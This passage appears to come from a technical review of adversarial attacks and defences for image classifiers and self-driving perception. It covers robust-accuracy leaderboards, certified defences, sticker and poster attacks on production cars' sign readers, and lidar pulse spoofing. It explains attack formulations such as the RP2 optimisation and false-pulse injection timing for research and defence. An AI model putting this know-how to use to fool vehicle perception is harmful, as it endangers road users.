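Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The original 2017 model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best score had reached 65.87% by October 2020, a gain of six or seven percentage points a year, and 75.28% by June 2024, a gain of about 2.6 points a year. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. Scores on ImageNet have risen faster, as the best was still 38.14% when *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* appeared in 2022.

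The leaderboard also omits a stronger ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large model on ImageNet and over a billion web images. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy, beating the leaderboard's best on both. The leaderboard's flat scores may therefore reflect who submits models as much as what is possible.

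### How far to trust the top scores

All three leading models in the table use MeanSparse, which is added to a network after adversarial training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) noticed that small variations in a network's internal signals carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them. Their method replaces any signal close to its average with that average. This raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

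The flat region around the average has zero gradient, which raises the same concern as the rounding defence in the previous section. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, but they offer two pieces of evidence that the improvement is real. The defended network also did better against a black-box attack that uses no gradients, and it kept most of its advantage against an adaptive attack they designed with full knowledge of the method. A small network with MeanSparse had 53.6% accuracy under the adaptive attack and 53.9% under the ordinary one, compared with 51.6% without MeanSparse.

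This is decent evidence for the small network, but the inventors designed the adaptive attack themselves and did not repeat the test on the record-holding models. Their attack avoids the flat regions, whereas Athalye and colleagues beat rounding by replacing the flat steps with a slope when computing the gradient. That would be a natural next test here. Until an outsider tries it, 73.71% is the safer figure for CIFAR-10 and 59.56% for the corresponding ImageNet model. The difference is small, since nearly all the robustness comes from the underlying adversarial training.

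With a small network and no extra data, the best methods in Pan and Yao's comparison reach only about 50%, so larger networks, longer training and extra images account for most of the other 25 points. Pan and Yao warn that adding hundreds of millions of generated images can make training and test data less distinct, and so make a model look more robust than it is. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found several top methods difficult to reproduce exactly, which suggests that small changes to the setup can affect the results.

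### Why perfect robust accuracy is out of reach

Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, fitted formulas to the results, and used them to predict the results of training with more computing. Part of the gain came from using computing more efficiently. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computing on more data, beat it by about one point.

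The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change it. But it suggests that scaling up the 2024 training method will not be enough to match human performance.

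The ceiling is 90% because attacks can change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model and asked three people and GPT-4 to classify them. They judged that 727 no longer showed the object on the label. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked convincingly like another animal. If the people had also classified the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.5%.

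The three people were members of the research team, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the examples clearly show that, at a limit of 8/255, some "adversarial examples" on very small pictures are really pictures of something else. A model that labels them as a person would should not be marked wrong. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, which means it still misclassifies about one in five of the valid images.

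### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model with older robust ones, but a buyer would compare it with the undefended model it replaces. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images and the best undefended model 0.5%, a roughly 13-fold difference. On ImageNet, the most robust model makes more than twice as many mistakes as the best undefended one.

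Part of that gap arises because the best undefended models use newer and larger networks. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same design, or a similar design where nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages are approximate because the baselines come from many papers with different training recipes, but there is little doubt that robust models lose accuracy.

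Scale seems to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues' model scores 83.9%, slightly above the median of 82.6% for undefended ImageNet models on Bunzel's list, but seven points below the best. A company that can afford to train on a billion images might accept that gap. If a traffic-sign reader processes thousands of ordinary signs for every attacked one, though, even a small loss of ordinary accuracy could cause more errors than the defence prevents.

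Suppose that adversarial training raises the error rate on ordinary signs from 1% to 3% and lowers the error rate on attacked signs from 100% to 40%. It then reduces total errors only if more than about one sign in 31 is attacked. A manufacturer might therefore decline a defence that works, although a lower rate of attack would justify it if errors on attacked signs were much more dangerous.

### Outside the trained limit

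Amini and colleagues tested one small network design on CIFAR-10 at several limits. The right-hand column below shows results for a model trained to resist changes of 8/255, without MeanSparse.

| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
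| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not reported | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 12.0% |

The defence has a large and real benefit. A change of two brightness steps ruins the ordinary model's accuracy but lowers the defended model's by only seven points. Protection declines gradually beyond the limit of 8/255, as one would expect if the attack were working properly, and little remains at twice that limit.

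Changing the kind of attack can reduce accuracy more than increasing its strength. Training against one measure of size carries over only partly to others. Wang and colleagues' model kept 70.4% accuracy under a limit on the Euclidean size of the change, but 46.7% under a limit on the sum of all changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small alterations to a network's first layers improve this carry-over. Colour shifts and warped shapes differ even more from the attacks used in training. The 3.3% accuracy in the benchmark that Dai and colleagues cite is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

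Stickers also exceed the usual limit on how much each pixel may change. A sticker can turn a white pixel black, a change of 255/255, while leaving most of the image unchanged. Training on images with stickers instead would again prepare the model only for the attacks its developers chose to include.

### Proofs by intervals and by noise

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a calculation that covers all of them. The most direct method, interval bound propagation, follows ranges of values through the network. In the original stop-sign model, changes of up to 0.02 let the first pixel range from 0.58 to 0.62 and the second from 0.34 to 0.38. The lowest possible score is 4 × 0.58 − 6 × 0.38 = 0.04, which is positive, so no change within this limit can fool the model. For a limit of 0.03, the lowest score is −0.06, so the proof fails because some changes within that limit do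 fool the model.

With one layer this calculation is exact. In a deep network the ranges widen at every layer because the method treats the values as independent, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything. Developers have to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow, and the memory and time required grow with the size of the model.

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and runs the network on them all. The system then outputs the most common classification. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and a larger standard deviation σ means stronger noise.

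If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The share of copies that give a certain answer therefore cannot change abruptly, even if the network behind it behaves erratically. Suppose that a share $p$ of the copies gives the winning answer. After a change of Euclidean size $d$, the share is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

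where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The winning answer keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, so the system is safe against every change smaller than the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model labels 99% of the noisy copies as a stop sign. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, so R ≈ 1.16. A change of size 0.5 could reduce the share of copies labelled correctly to 91% at worst, and a change of size 1 could reduce it to 63%. For changes larger than 1.16, the answer may still be right, but it is no longer guaranteed.

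In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the system estimates a lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. Even if the network gives all of 100,000 copies the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, and R is only 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A larger σ would give a larger radius, but the added noise would also make the object harder for the network to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to each colour value is already half of the full brightness range.

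### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, a total Euclidean size of 1.16 allows a change of $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$ per value, or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. Shifting every value by a full grey level is therefore outside the guarantee. The guarantee covers larger changes to fewer values, such as any change of eight grey levels to about 1,370 values, less than 1% of the image.

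A sticker is far larger on this measure. If it covers 2% of the values and changes each by half the brightness range, its size is $0.5 \times \sqrt{3{,}011} \approx 27$. Certifying a change of this size would require a σ of about 7, even if the classifier gave the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies. The noise would then be seven times as strong as the whole range from black to white, too strong for any classifier to recognise a sign.

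Certified accuracy, the share of images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius, has improved substantially. The first strong ImageNet result, in 2019, was 49% at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 a team that included Nicholas Carlini, who has co-authored many successful attacks, reached 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with an off-the-shelf denoising model. The team used the same proof and improved the result by estimating the original images more accurately. But a radius of 0.5 is small. If the change is spread evenly across the whole image, each value can shift by only a third of a grey level.

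### Certificates for patches

Patches and stickers make up nearly half of the 65 or so physical attacks listed in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025). A useful certificate for such attacks should hold for any change the attacker makes within an area of limited size. Masking defences provide this by covering the sticker, which removes the attacker's influence, but the defender has to do so without knowing where the sticker is.

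PatchCleanser, which a Princeton group published in 2022, solves this with a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers any possible patch completely. Take a square patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Masks of 64 by 64 pixels, in six positions across and six down, are enough. The system then works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
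2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. If the minority answer survives all the second masks, the system returns it.
3. If no minority answer survives, the system returns the majority answer from the first round.

The proof assumes that the network classifies the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one mask in the first round hides it, and the network gives the correct answer under that mask. If that answer is in the minority, it passes the second round, because the patch stays hidden in every image of that round. If it is in the majority, each wrong minority answer fails when the second round adds the mask that hides the patch. The system therefore returns the correct answer whatever the attacker drew on the patch.

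On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%, only slightly lower than without the defence. This is the same sticker that was far outside the smoothing guarantee. The condition for certification is hard to meet because two masks together can hide 16% of the image. A larger patch needs larger masks, which eventually hide the object itself.

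Running time is the other drawback. Even when all the masks give the same prediction, the system has to classify each image 36 times. For a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, that means 1,080 classifications a second for one sign, not counting any second round. PatchCURE, a 2024 successor that shares authors with PatchCleanser, reports that the strongest patch defences usually need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Its own design is adjustable, and the fastest version runs about as quickly as an undefended model but loses some accuracy and certified robustness.

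The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the attacker, and does not cover one who uses two separate stickers or a sticker larger than the defender planned for. It applies only to classifying an image that already shows the object, while a car first has to find the sign in a wide scene. If a sticker makes the car miss the sign altogether, the certified classifier is never run on it.

### Whether a certificate provides security

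In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that such guarantees may give users a false sense of security. Their central objection is that the certified radius, which papers often describe as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and that the model's current answer may itself be wrong.

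The stop-sign model illustrates this. Because the model is linear, the radius certified by smoothing equals the exact distance to the boundary between the classes. At the original image (0.60, 0.36), this radius is 0.24/√52, or about 0.033. Suppose an attacker ignores the limit and changes the image to (0.50, 0.46). The model misclassifies the attacked image, but the certified radius there is 0.105, about three times the radius at the original. An operator who trusted inputs with large certified radii would trust the attacked image more than the original.

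Cullen and colleagues give an even simpler case, a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with 75% probability. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would give every image a valid certificate of radius 0.34, even though the classifier is useless.

A certificate for one measure of the size of a change to an image gives much weaker protection under another, as the example with single grey levels shows, and little or none against rotations or shifts. Attackers who can see certificates can use them to work out where adversarial examples may lie, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Published papers seldom compare methods' running time and memory use in a way that would help a buyer choose. The rounding of numbers in a computer may also undermine a correct proof, as researchers found in differential privacy, a field with similar mathematical guarantees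 for personal data.

These points are right about a single certificate on a single input of unknown origin, but they are weaker against certified accuracy, which describes a whole population of images. If a system certifies 62% of representative test images against a 2% patch, it will classify at least about 62% of similar images correctly under any such attack, even if it cannot tell which inputs an attacker has altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the certified bound. They object mainly to users who forget that condition.

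A correct certificate, however narrow, holds against any later attack within its terms, apart from the small statistical error that smoothing allows. No other defence in this field offers this assurance. It is valuable because later attacks have broken other defences, provided that the certificate's terms describe something an attacker would actually do.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define a robust model as one whose performance stays within a permitted tolerance over a specified range of changes. By that definition, a claim that a model is "certified" is incomplete unless it includes the range and the tolerance. A certificate against invisible noise is of limited use for road signs. A certificate against a single sticker of known size covers a realistic attack, but only some of the changes that a car manufacturer has to consider.

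### Readiness of the two families

The four questions from the first section give fairly similar answers on realism and quite different ones on attackers and cost.

| Question | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Patch masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most realistic test | Stored images | Stored images | Stored images |
| Attacker who knows the defence | White-box attacks since 2017 have lowered scores but not to zero | The proof covers every attacker within the radius | The proof covers every attacker with one patch of the stated size |
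| Cost | About nine times the training, and usually several points of ordinary accuracy; no added delay | Many noisy copies per image, and accuracy lost to noise | Little ordinary accuracy, but often 10 to 100 times the computing per image |
| Outside confirmation | Strong for the basic method, weaker for the newest additions | Anyone can check the proof, but each program needs its own audit | The same |

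Adversarial training fits level 4, a complete method that works in the laboratory. Unlike most of the defences in the previous section, it has kept that level after years of hostile testing by outsiders. Randomised smoothing also reaches level 4 for small changes spread over an image, but it is closer to level 2 for stickers, because the radius it would need cannot be achieved in practice. Patch masking deserves a 4 for classifying single images. Cullen and colleagues likewise describe research projects on certification as having low levels of technology readiness.

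None of the results above involved a moving camera or a finished product. Level 5 would require footage of real signs with real stickers, in which the patch changes size and shape from frame to frame, glare and motion blur alter the rest of the picture, and the system must find the sign before classifying it. Patch masking seems the better candidate for such a test, since its guarantee at least concerns attacks of this kind. A team could add adversarial training to try to cover small changes as well, although defences can interfere with one another. The simplest useful experiment would be to drive past a sign with a sticker of known size and count the frames in which the certificate's condition holds.

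## Stickers on traffic signs, tested on production cars

Attacks on stop signs are the most studied kind of attack on the AI in self-driving cars, but for years researchers tested them mainly on vision models alone. When one group tried three leading attacks on four production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations it tested had no effect. Part of this resistance may come from a feature that keeps detected signs in memory. Nobody has shown that carmakers built this feature as a defence, and it probably helps a different kind of attacker.

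### Hiding and appearing attacks

A car's sign reader relies on an object detector, a network that searches each camera frame for objects, draws a box around each one and names it. A hiding attack puts stickers on a real sign so that the detector misses it. An appearing attack puts up a poster that the detector takes for a sign, although a person would not. A hidden stop sign could send a car through a junction, and a false one could make it brake in fast traffic. (A sign with a written command is a different attack, aimed at driving models that read text.)

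In 2017, news outlets reported that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, while one group of researchers argued that adversarial examples in object detection for such cars were no cause for worry. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, recount how the ShapeShifter and RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) papers overturned this view in 2018 by fooling detectors with printed signs. In 2019, an attack called SIB (Seeing Isn't Believing) hid stop signs at distances of 5 to 25 metres, with success rates from 32% to 94%.

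A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and a printer has to be able to reproduce its colours. RP2 builds both requirements into the attacker's optimisation problem, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\,J\left(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\right)\right]$$

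The mask $M$ restricts the change $\delta$ to the surface of the sign. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small, and the second, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. The third term averages the loss $J$ over photographs $x_i$ of the sign in different conditions, and $T_i$ resizes and turns the sticker to fit each one. The loss falls as the output of the model $f_\theta$ moves towards the attacker's chosen answer $y^*$, so here the attacker minimises it.

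### Thirty combinations on four cars

By 2024, researchers had tried only two of the six main sticker and poster attacks on a commercial car, each on a single model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference. They list five recent models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they tested.

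One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues tried three hiding attacks on each: RP2, SIB and FTE (Fooling the Eyes, 2022). These were the only hiding attacks whose inventors had shown that printed versions transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues built each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, so they tested each function with six altered signs.

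None of the attacks' inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors. On the original test models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones or better. RP2 scored 60.5% against a published 63.5%, SIB 84.5% against 60.5%, and FTE 98.7% against 98.8%. The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies.

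The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car towards the sign from about 50 metres away, kept to the local limit of 5 mph and repeated each test three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5 hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between academic models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but worked in all three runs of one combination. FTE failed on all four cars tested, although it had the highest published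 rate, 89.8%, and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car.

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from defining success differently. Earlier work mostly measured the share of camera frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, and a single correct frame may be enough for the attack to fail on a drive. Their measure is closer to what matters to a driver, but it is still based only on an icon on a display. They did not test whether any car would stop or drive on by itself.

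Three runs are too few to settle any one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 20. The 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it includes every car sold by the five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

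### How the cars remember signs

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still retained the sign in every run. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation: the car stores the type and position of a sign and discards them only after passing that position. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of one object from frame to frame, usually discards a hidden object within three seconds.

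The feature makes sense for ordinary driving. A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and a stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry blocks the view for a moment.

It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has ten moments when it could detect and store a sign, and an attack works with a probability of 90% at each, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work at all ten, because the car stores the sign after one detection, so it succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An appearing attack has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^{10}$, or almost exactly 100%. If the probability at each moment is 50% instead, a hiding attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time and an appearing attack about 99.9%.

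Assuming that successes are independent is a simplification. They tend to occur together because the sticker and the detector stay the same throughout the approach and the light hardly changes. If successes always occurred together, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. Real drives probably fall between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation, with one formula for hiding attacks (SysHA) and one for appearing attacks (SysAA):

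$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the detector first recognises an unaltered sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car travels at speed $v$ and must see a sign for a time $t$ before storing it, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign, or $d/(nvt)$ in each stretch. Wang and colleagues consider two to five chances realistic at normal speeds. With five chances and an attack that works in half the frames, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. These formulas also multiply the probabilities as if they were independent.

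Most earlier papers report an attack's average success rate over all frames, which can be badly misleading. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50%. On a car with this memory, such an attack would always fail if it aimed to hide a sign and always succeed if it aimed to make one appear.

RP2 is a real example. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the detector it was built for, it hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but the formula estimates that it would succeed in only 6.6% of drives. The corresponding figures are 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. RP2 optimises an average over photographs, so good results at one distance can compensate for bad ones at another. An attacker who knew about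 the memory would concentrate on the worst distance instead.

The formula also reverses the ranking of SIB's two versions. The hiding version looks about three times as effective as the appearing version when measured frame by frame on the detector the attack was built for. But the estimated success rate over a whole drive is 87.6% for the appearing version and 45.1% for the hiding version. On other detectors, the estimates fall to 64.2% and 12.4%.

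Some refinements of appearing attacks also matter little. One published design nests a pattern for short distances inside a pattern for long distances. It raised RP2's average over frames by 22 percentage points, but the estimate for whole drives rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### Why memory is only part of the explanation

The results for each function show that memory alone cannot account for the failed attacks.

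| Car | Function | Remembers a hidden sign | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The only car that failed had the memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. Most of the stickers may never have fooled the commercial detectors in any frame, in which case the memory made no difference. Maps cannot explain the resistance, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a car park roof. Wang and colleagues call the memory a potential major factor, which seems about right. They could not see the detectors' frame-by-frame outputs or switch the memory off, so they could not separate the possible causes.

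The low test speed is another reason for caution. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. If it needs one second to store a sign, the slow drive gives it around 22 chances instead of three or four. By Wang and colleagues' formula, hiding a sign was therefore harder in the test on the roof than it would be on an ordinary road. Some of the failed attacks might work at 30 mph, but only if the detector is vulnerable to them.

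### When a fooled model does not mislead the car

Shen and colleagues had already warned about the gap between model-level and system-level results. They reviewed 53 papers on the security of driving AI, published from 2017 onwards. Of these, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented effective defences, including three that did both. Research on drone security was split almost evenly between attacks and defences.

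Only 3 of the 8 defence papers included any form of adaptive attack. One of the three ran existing attacks against the defence, which would hardly count as adaptive under Athalye and colleagues' definition. All the defences tried either to detect attacks or to make them less effective. At least one was too slow for the car's cameras and lidar.

About three quarters of the evaluations tested only the AI component under attack. For camera-based object detection, just 7.4% tested the whole driving system, whereas every attack paper in a comparable review of drone security tested the whole system. Expense is an obvious reason for the lack of whole-system tests in driving, since a self-driving research vehicle can cost $250,000.

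To make such tests cheaper, Shen and colleagues built PASS, a platform that connects driving software to a simulated car and road. They used it to test three attacks, ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB, on a stop sign at a junction, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in varying light and weather. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but the simulated car ran the stop sign only at 10 mph, and only with two of the three versions of the driving software. RP2 and SIB never caused the car to run the sign.

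The main reason was an ordinary object tracker. It registered a sign after 4 frames and dropped it only after 40 missed frames in a row (two seconds). At 10 mph a car covers about 9 metres in that time, roughly the range in which ShapeShifter worked best. At 30 mph it covers 27 metres, and a single detection within that distance restarts the count.

Driving the car slowly therefore helps an attacker if the software forgets a sign after two seconds, but hurts the attacker if the software remembers the sign until the car has passed it. Test results from one car's software can easily be wrong for another's.

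PASS has its own limits. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce SIB, so they simulated it from its published success rates. They also compared the detector's confidence scores in simulation with its scores on 20 real drives past a printed ShapeShifter sign. The average correlation was 0.75, which is good, but results on the road could still differ.

Other parts of a driving system can also overrule a fooled model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the CARLA simulator and tested three driving programs from a public competition. Patches meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program. To steer the car off course, a patch had to get past the program's controller as well as fool the model. Two of the programs also ignored the model's planned path if it pointed too far from the next GPS target.

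A newer review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found that evidence about whole vehicles is still scarce. The reviewers started with 9,748 search results from 2017 to early 2024 and read 50 papers in full. Only 21 met their criteria, which included a reported failure of the vehicle and not just of the model. Their count covers only attacks and includes drones, so comparing it with the earlier 53 does not show a trend. In March 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* still described a critical gap in knowledge about how different attacks affect real vehicle hardware.

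Attackers can narrow the gap by designing attacks for the whole vehicle. One of the 21 papers presents SysAdv, a 2023 attack that accounts for physical properties such as how hard the car can brake. Doing so raised the success rate by about 70%.

### Posters that fooled two production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they had only calculations to support their claim that memory makes appearing attacks easier. A later test supports the claim. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an attack called DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art. At each step, the attack uses YOLO v5 to measure how strongly the picture resembles a chosen sign, then adjusts the picture to increase the resemblance. Making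 one picture takes 27 minutes on a single processor.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars from leading brands past them, ten times in each scenario. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. In PASS, a false stop sign made with DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Appearing attacks from earlier work caused no unnecessary stops, because the simulated car recognised the false signs only when it was already close.

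The posters were not perfectly disguised. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, 21% thought they showed a real sign, and only 41% thought they might see such an image in daily life. The test covered just two cars and two kinds of sign on a sunny afternoon. An observer read the results from the cars' displays, and the test did not show a production car braking for a false sign.

Even so, 97% is a very different result from 6.67%. The claim that attacks on sign readers are mature was too strong for hiding attacks, because the usual measure did not account for anything that happens after a single frame. The same measure can underestimate the threat from appearing attacks.

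### Readiness of the defences

Wang and colleagues left defences to future work, but they note that memory changes how good a defence has to be. Against a hiding attack, it has to restore only one detection that the car can store, whereas against an appearing attack it has to work every time. A patch-masking certificate like those in the previous section would therefore be useful against hiding attacks even if it held in only a few frames of the approach. Suppose a defence cuts the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 10% at each of five independent moments. A hiding attack then almost never succeeds, but an appearing attack still succeeds 41% of the time.

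Existing defences fall well short of that. Ma and colleagues tested several against DiffSign, using the YOLO v5 object detector rather than a car. NutNet, which looks for regions that differ statistically from normal images, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of ordinary signs. With NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of ordinary signs, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. ContraNet, which checks whether an object's meaning matches its visual features, caught the posters only when they had no text. Simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression helped somewhat at high strength, but some attacks still succeeded.

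Chen and colleagues also tested filters on stop-sign images. Random noise cut the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating signs, to 70.5%, and blurring the images raised it to 94.6%. Auto-PGD, a strong gradient attack, did far less damage than the noise, leaving the score at 95.1%. By the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend, this suggests that the attack stalled, unless the noise was much larger than the change Auto-PGD was allowed to make. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that any filter would stop a capable attacker.

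These dedicated defences fit level 3 on the readiness scale, since each has some experimental support but none combines good protection with normal detection of ordinary signs. Spatial memorisation is at level 9 as a driving feature, because customers' cars already use it, but it also deserves no more than a 3 as a defence against hiding attacks. The tests used real cars, but the attacks were not adapted to the memory, and nobody has measured its effect separately. A manufacturer could measure this by repeating the drives at normal speed with the memory on and off.

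The evidence also needs confirmation from other groups. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the papers on the four-car tests and DiffSign, as well as the 2022 review, so the most realistic results on traffic signs come from overlapping teams. The commercial tests found no protection against posters. If a car stores detected signs in memory, a single false detection can persist until the car has passed the poster.

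## False distance readings in lidar and stereo cameras

A car that misreads a traffic sign can still avoid a collision if it knows how far away other objects are. Most self-driving cars measure distance with lidar, while some vehicles and robots do so by comparing images from two cameras. An attacker can falsify either measurement, often without knowing anything about the neural network that interprets it. Commercial lidars already have two features that hinder such attacks, but one of them, pulse fingerprinting, failed in tests against attackers who adapted to it.

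### Distance from the travel time of light

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and measures the time $t$ until the echo returns. Light travels at a known speed $c$ and covers the distance $d$ twice, so

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means the object is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, which software searches for cars and people.

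A simple lidar cannot distinguish the echo of its own pulse from other light of the same wavelength. If a false pulse arrives 133 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point at 20 metres. An injection attack adds enough of these points to make a nonexistent object appear. A removal attack floods the sensor with strong pulses that mask the real echoes, so a pedestrian's points vanish or scatter to random distances.

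### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

First-generation sensors such as Velodyne's VLP-16 (2016) and VLP-32c (2017) scan in a fixed pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can time false pulses to appear in a chosen direction and at a chosen distance. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares these sensors with models sold since 2019, most of which randomise the timing of their pulses. Because an attacker can't predict when the next measurement will begin, it is very hard to place a false object.

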